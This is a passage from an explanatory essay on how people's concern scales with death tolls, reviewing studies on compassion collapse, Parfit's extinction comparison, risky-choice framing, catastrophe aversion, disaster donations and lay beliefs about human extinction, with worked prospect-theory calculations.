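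Evidence of compassion collapse has to show that people care less in total as the number of victims grows. Psychophysical numbing is easy to confuse with collapse because the loss curve can make people reluctant to help a fixed number of victims when many others are in need, even while their concern about the disaster as a whole keeps rising. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats this reluctance as one sign that compassion fades, but the reluctance alone doesn't distinguish collapse from numbing.

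The flood experiment found no such fall in spending, but the results were different when the same 25 people lay in a brain scanner. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler showed them 200 short headlines about real people in danger, in groups ranging from one person to tens of thousands, and then revealed whether those people had lived or died. Another 100 headlines were about possible losses of credits, which were entries in a lottery for £50 prizes.

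Activity in several brain areas rose with the number of credits at risk. As the number of people at risk in the UK rose, activity increased in no area and decreased in many, including areas involved in thinking about other people. For people abroad, activity was low for a single person, higher for groups of 2 to 500 and low again for larger groups. Earlier work had suggested this pattern, but the researchers tested specifically for it only after noticing it in their data.

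The researchers consider the results for UK lives consistent with compassion collapse, not psychophysical numbing. But lower brain activity does not necessarily mean less concern. The same participants offered more money to save more lives and rated headlines about larger groups as more upsetting. When the headlines revealed who had lived or died, all three brain areas that the researchers had chosen in advance showed a difference between responses to deaths and to survivals that grew with the number of people involved. The study had only 25 participants, mostly young and left-leaning, and the researchers advise caution about the spending results until larger studies replicate them.

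## What does the curve imply for judgements of catastrophe?

Suppose people judge a catastrophe by its death toll, with zero deaths as the reference point. With an exponent of 0.71, the average for monetary losses, the first 1% of the population to die accounts for about 3.8% of the loss felt if everyone died, and the last 1% for about 0.7%. The final deaths in an extinction would therefore count least. The same curve should make people willing to gamble with mass death, because a loss ten times as large feels less than ten times as bad.

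### The last deaths

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was bigger, because the survivors of a 99% war could rebuild, while extinction would also destroy humanity's whole future.

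Derek Parfit guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a nuclear war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and changed 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Of the 257 British participants who saw the plain version, 213 ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. When asked which difference was greater, only 23% of these 213 chose the one between 80% and 100% dead.

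As Parfit thought, most people judge the difference between nobody dying and 80% of humanity dying to be greater than the difference between 80% and 100% dying. This is weak evidence for diminishing sensitivity. The first step involves four times as many deaths as the second, so someone who gave every death equal weight would make the same judgement. An exponent of 0.71 only raises the first step's share of the felt loss from 80% to 85%. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would have been a better test, because the two steps would then have involved equal numbers of deaths.

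No plausible curve over deaths gives Parfit's ranking either. The exponent would have to be above 3.1 for the last 20% of deaths to outweigh the first 80%, and about 69 for the last 1% to outweigh the first 99%. Parfit reached his ranking by counting future lives as well. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives. If people counted all of those as lost, going from 80% dead to extinction would feel about 25,000 times as bad as going from nobody dead to 80%, even with an exponent of 0.71, and about 14 times as bad with the exponent of 0.19 from the flood experiment. Whether people count future lives therefore matters much more to the ranking than how sharply the curve bends.

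Other versions of the experiment support this. The table shows what share of the people who ranked the three outcomes as expected thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
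| Any survivors' descendants live in a far better world | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US sample. The proportions affected were 80% and 100% every time, so a fixed curve over proportions cannot explain the changes. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims, which draws their attention to the immediate deaths, and that many don't think about the long-term future unless something prompts them to. The reminder that extinction would leave humanity with no future may have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for. But among people who already considered preventing such risks the most important cause, 86% of the 28 who saw the plain version and gave the expected ranking agreed with Parfit without the reminder.

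### Gambling with mass death

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, while in the second, 78% chose the gamble.

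The reversal has held up well, although it is usually smaller than in the original study. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) analyzed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries in the first months of the pandemic. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences of the COVID-19 outbreak*, which describes the wider survey, reports that 66% took the certain option when it meant saving lives and 63% took the gamble when the options mentioned deaths. *Online panels in social science research* compares several samples, and in each a modest majority, between 57% and 63%, gambled when the options mentioned deaths.

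The wording matters because it affects whether people think about gains or losses. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe an experiment by the political scientist James Druckman, who stated both the deaths and the lives saved for each option. In that version, 43% of people chose the certain option, compared with 68% when he mentioned only lives saved and 23% when he mentioned only deaths. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, calls prospect theory the leading explanation for such reversals, but points out that it doesn't explain why about a quarter of people choose the other way.

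The value function explains only part of the preference for the gamble. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels 0.95 times as bad as 400 certain deaths. The 1992 formula for decision weights gives a two-thirds chance of a loss a weight of only 0.56, which lowers the figure to 0.81.

With small probabilities, decision weights have the opposite effect. Compare a certain loss of 100 million lives with a 10% chance of losing a billion. The expected number of deaths is the same. A billion deaths feel 10^0.88, or about 7.6, times as bad as 100 million, so on the curve alone the gamble feels less bad than the certain loss:

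0.10 × 7.6 = 0.76

But the formula gives a 10% chance of a loss a weight of 0.17, and the gamble then feels worse:

0.17 × 7.6 = 1.29

The curve always favours the gamble in choices like this, while the extra weight on small probabilities favours the certain loss. With the 1992 numbers, the preference switches at a probability of about 25%. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar switch with money. Their students typically considered a 90% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $155 for certain, less than the average loss of $180. They considered a 10% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $23 for certain, more than the average loss of $20.

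The next table shows how bad each gamble feels compared with the certain loss. Below 1, the gamble is preferable.

| Certain deaths | Gamble | Exponent 0.88, no decision weights | Exponent 0.88, 1992 weights | Exponent 0.71, 1992 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2/3 chance of 600 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 100 million | 10% chance of 1 billion | 0.76 | 1.29 | 0.87 |
| 10 million | 1% chance of 1 billion | 0.58 | 2.28 | 1.04 |

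Lowering the exponent to 0.71 makes the 10% gamble preferable again. Prospect theory therefore makes no firm prediction about unlikely catastrophes unless someone has measured both the curve and the decision weights for deaths. The 1% row is especially uncertain because the weighting formula is unreliable for such small probabilities.

### Accidents and disasters

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies of how people compare risks with the same expected number of deaths. They call a person catastrophe averse for preferring the risk whose possible death tolls are less spread out, and catastrophe accepting for preferring the other. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

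In one of these studies, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff varied the number of deaths and the probability, and in every version at least 70% of people chose the gamble over a sure loss of life. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84 for deaths, close to the 1992 figure for money.

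These results fit the curve, but decision weights should have pushed people towards catastrophe aversion when large accidents were unlikely. Rheinberger and Treich think that people either don't weight probabilities this way when lives are at stake or, more probably, that other psychological factors outweigh this effect. A more strongly curved value function could be one such factor.

Fairness can also lead people to make catastrophe-accepting choices. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way. All but one participant chose equal doses, which counts as catastrophe accepting because it spreads the possible death tolls slightly more. But the variance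 is 9 instead of 8.75, far too small a difference to explain near-unanimity, and the participants almost always chose the option they considered fairer.

The type of accident also matters. A study of power generation found that people were averse to nuclear catastrophes and considered how many people would die in an accident, not how likely it was. Most of the problems in the review involved fewer than 1,000 people, so they provide little evidence about disasters that could kill millions.

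Donations after natural disasters provide evidence from real decisions and larger death tolls. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Disaster Relief Donations Track Number of People Killed, Not Survivors*, Evangelidis and Van den Bergh estimated that private donors gave about $9,300 for each person killed. This estimate assumes that every death adds the same amount, so it cannot show whether each additional death adds less as the toll rises.

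In *The donation response to natural disasters*, Smith, Ottoni-Wilhelm and Scharf reanalyzed the data on a logarithmic scale, which allows the effect of each further death to shrink or grow. Donations rose with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.47, so a disaster that killed ten times as many people received about three times as much money. This looks like diminishing sensitivity, but the pattern changed when they analyzed the eight deadliest disasters separately from the other 116. The exponent was 0.26 for the 116 and 1.5 for the eight, where twice as many deaths went with nearly three times as much money.

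If that figure is right, donors became more sensitive to deaths at the top of the scale, the opposite of what the value function predicts. But with only eight disasters, a few exceptional appeals strongly affect the estimates. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, for example, received heavy television coverage at Christmas, when many people were watching and there was little other news.

Donations are also a poor measure of how people value deaths, because the money can only help survivors. Evangelidis and Van den Bergh suspected that donors relied on the death toll because the number of people "affected" was too vague. When they replaced "affected" with "homeless" in an experiment, participants thought that aid should depend on the number of homeless people.

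### From birds to extinction

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied scope neglect to global risks in a 2008 chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. Citing the studies of birds, refugees and drinking water, he argued that when a possible death toll rises from 10 million to 100 million, people do not become ten times as determined to prevent it. If the curve has an exponent of 0.71, the larger toll would feel about five times as bad. If the exponent is 0.32, as in the study of war deaths, it would feel about twice as bad.

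The warning is well supported. If people offer about the same amount to save 2,000 birds or 200,000, their lack of extra alarm at a larger number is poor evidence that the larger number matters little. These studies provide weaker support for claims about how people value human survival. The oil ponds killed at most about 2% of the migrating birds, the refugee experiments concerned a few thousand lives at a time, and the war study measured how large a death toll seems. None of them covered the loss of an entire species or its future. Kahneman and Tversky also made an exception for intolerable losses, and extinction is an obvious candidate. Yudkowsky himself suggested that people think about extinction differently from smaller tragedies, which is another reason not to extend the curve to it.

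Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. A second group first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million people, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%.

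The world has about 8,000 times as many people as that city, so with an exponent of 0.71, losing everyone would feel about 590 times as bad as losing the city. Even someone who would make saving the city the top priority only if its destruction were otherwise certain should then make preventing extinction the top priority at a 0.17% chance. But half of the second group required a chance of at least 9.5%, which implies an exponent of 0.26 or less.

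This calculation assumes that people multiply the chance of a disaster by how bad it feels, which they may not do. The question about the city roughly halved the required likelihood but did not make people give extinction a higher priority relative to issues such as healthcare and education. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed.

### How much should each life count?

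We need a standard for the right response before we can call any of these responses neglect. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2023, first published in 2007) offers two standards. The first values every life equally, and the second gives large losses more than their proportional weight because they threaten a community's survival. Dickert and colleagues write the second as a curve whose exponent is 1 up to some threshold and above 1 beyond it. Both standards conflict with diminishing sensitivity, but they have different implications for the disease problem. Someone who values every life equally should be indifferent between the two programmes, while someone who fears for the group's survival might reject the gamble.

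The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds a view similar to the second standard. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Dickert and colleagues note that such a view could justify helping the smaller refugee camp if the deaths there threatened the whole camp's survival. They also mention the philosopher John Taurek, who denied that the values of different lives can be added up.

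Spreading deaths out is not always better. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must choose among four planes, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is the same however they travel, but if they fly together, there is almost no chance that some will be left to grieve for the others. By contrast, the US president and vice president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. People who accept a larger possible disaster may therefore have a good reason unrelated to numbness to large numbers.

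Neither standard determines how much money someone should offer. People offered $80 a year to save 2,000 birds. At that rate, saving 200,000 would have cost each household $8,000 a year. People who cared a hundred times as much about the larger number could still refuse to pay that, because they have limited money and other uses for it. Spending can also rise more slowly than the number of lives saved if each additional life costs less to save.

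A limited budget can explain why offers level off, but it less convincingly explains why the average rose only from $80 to $88, because most households could have paid much more. It also cannot explain the results of the refugee experiments, in which the students spent none of their own money.

The argument is stronger for public priorities, where helping one cause leaves less for others. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median respondent thought the world should spend 11% of its income on this and estimated that it spent 2%. But when a different group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.
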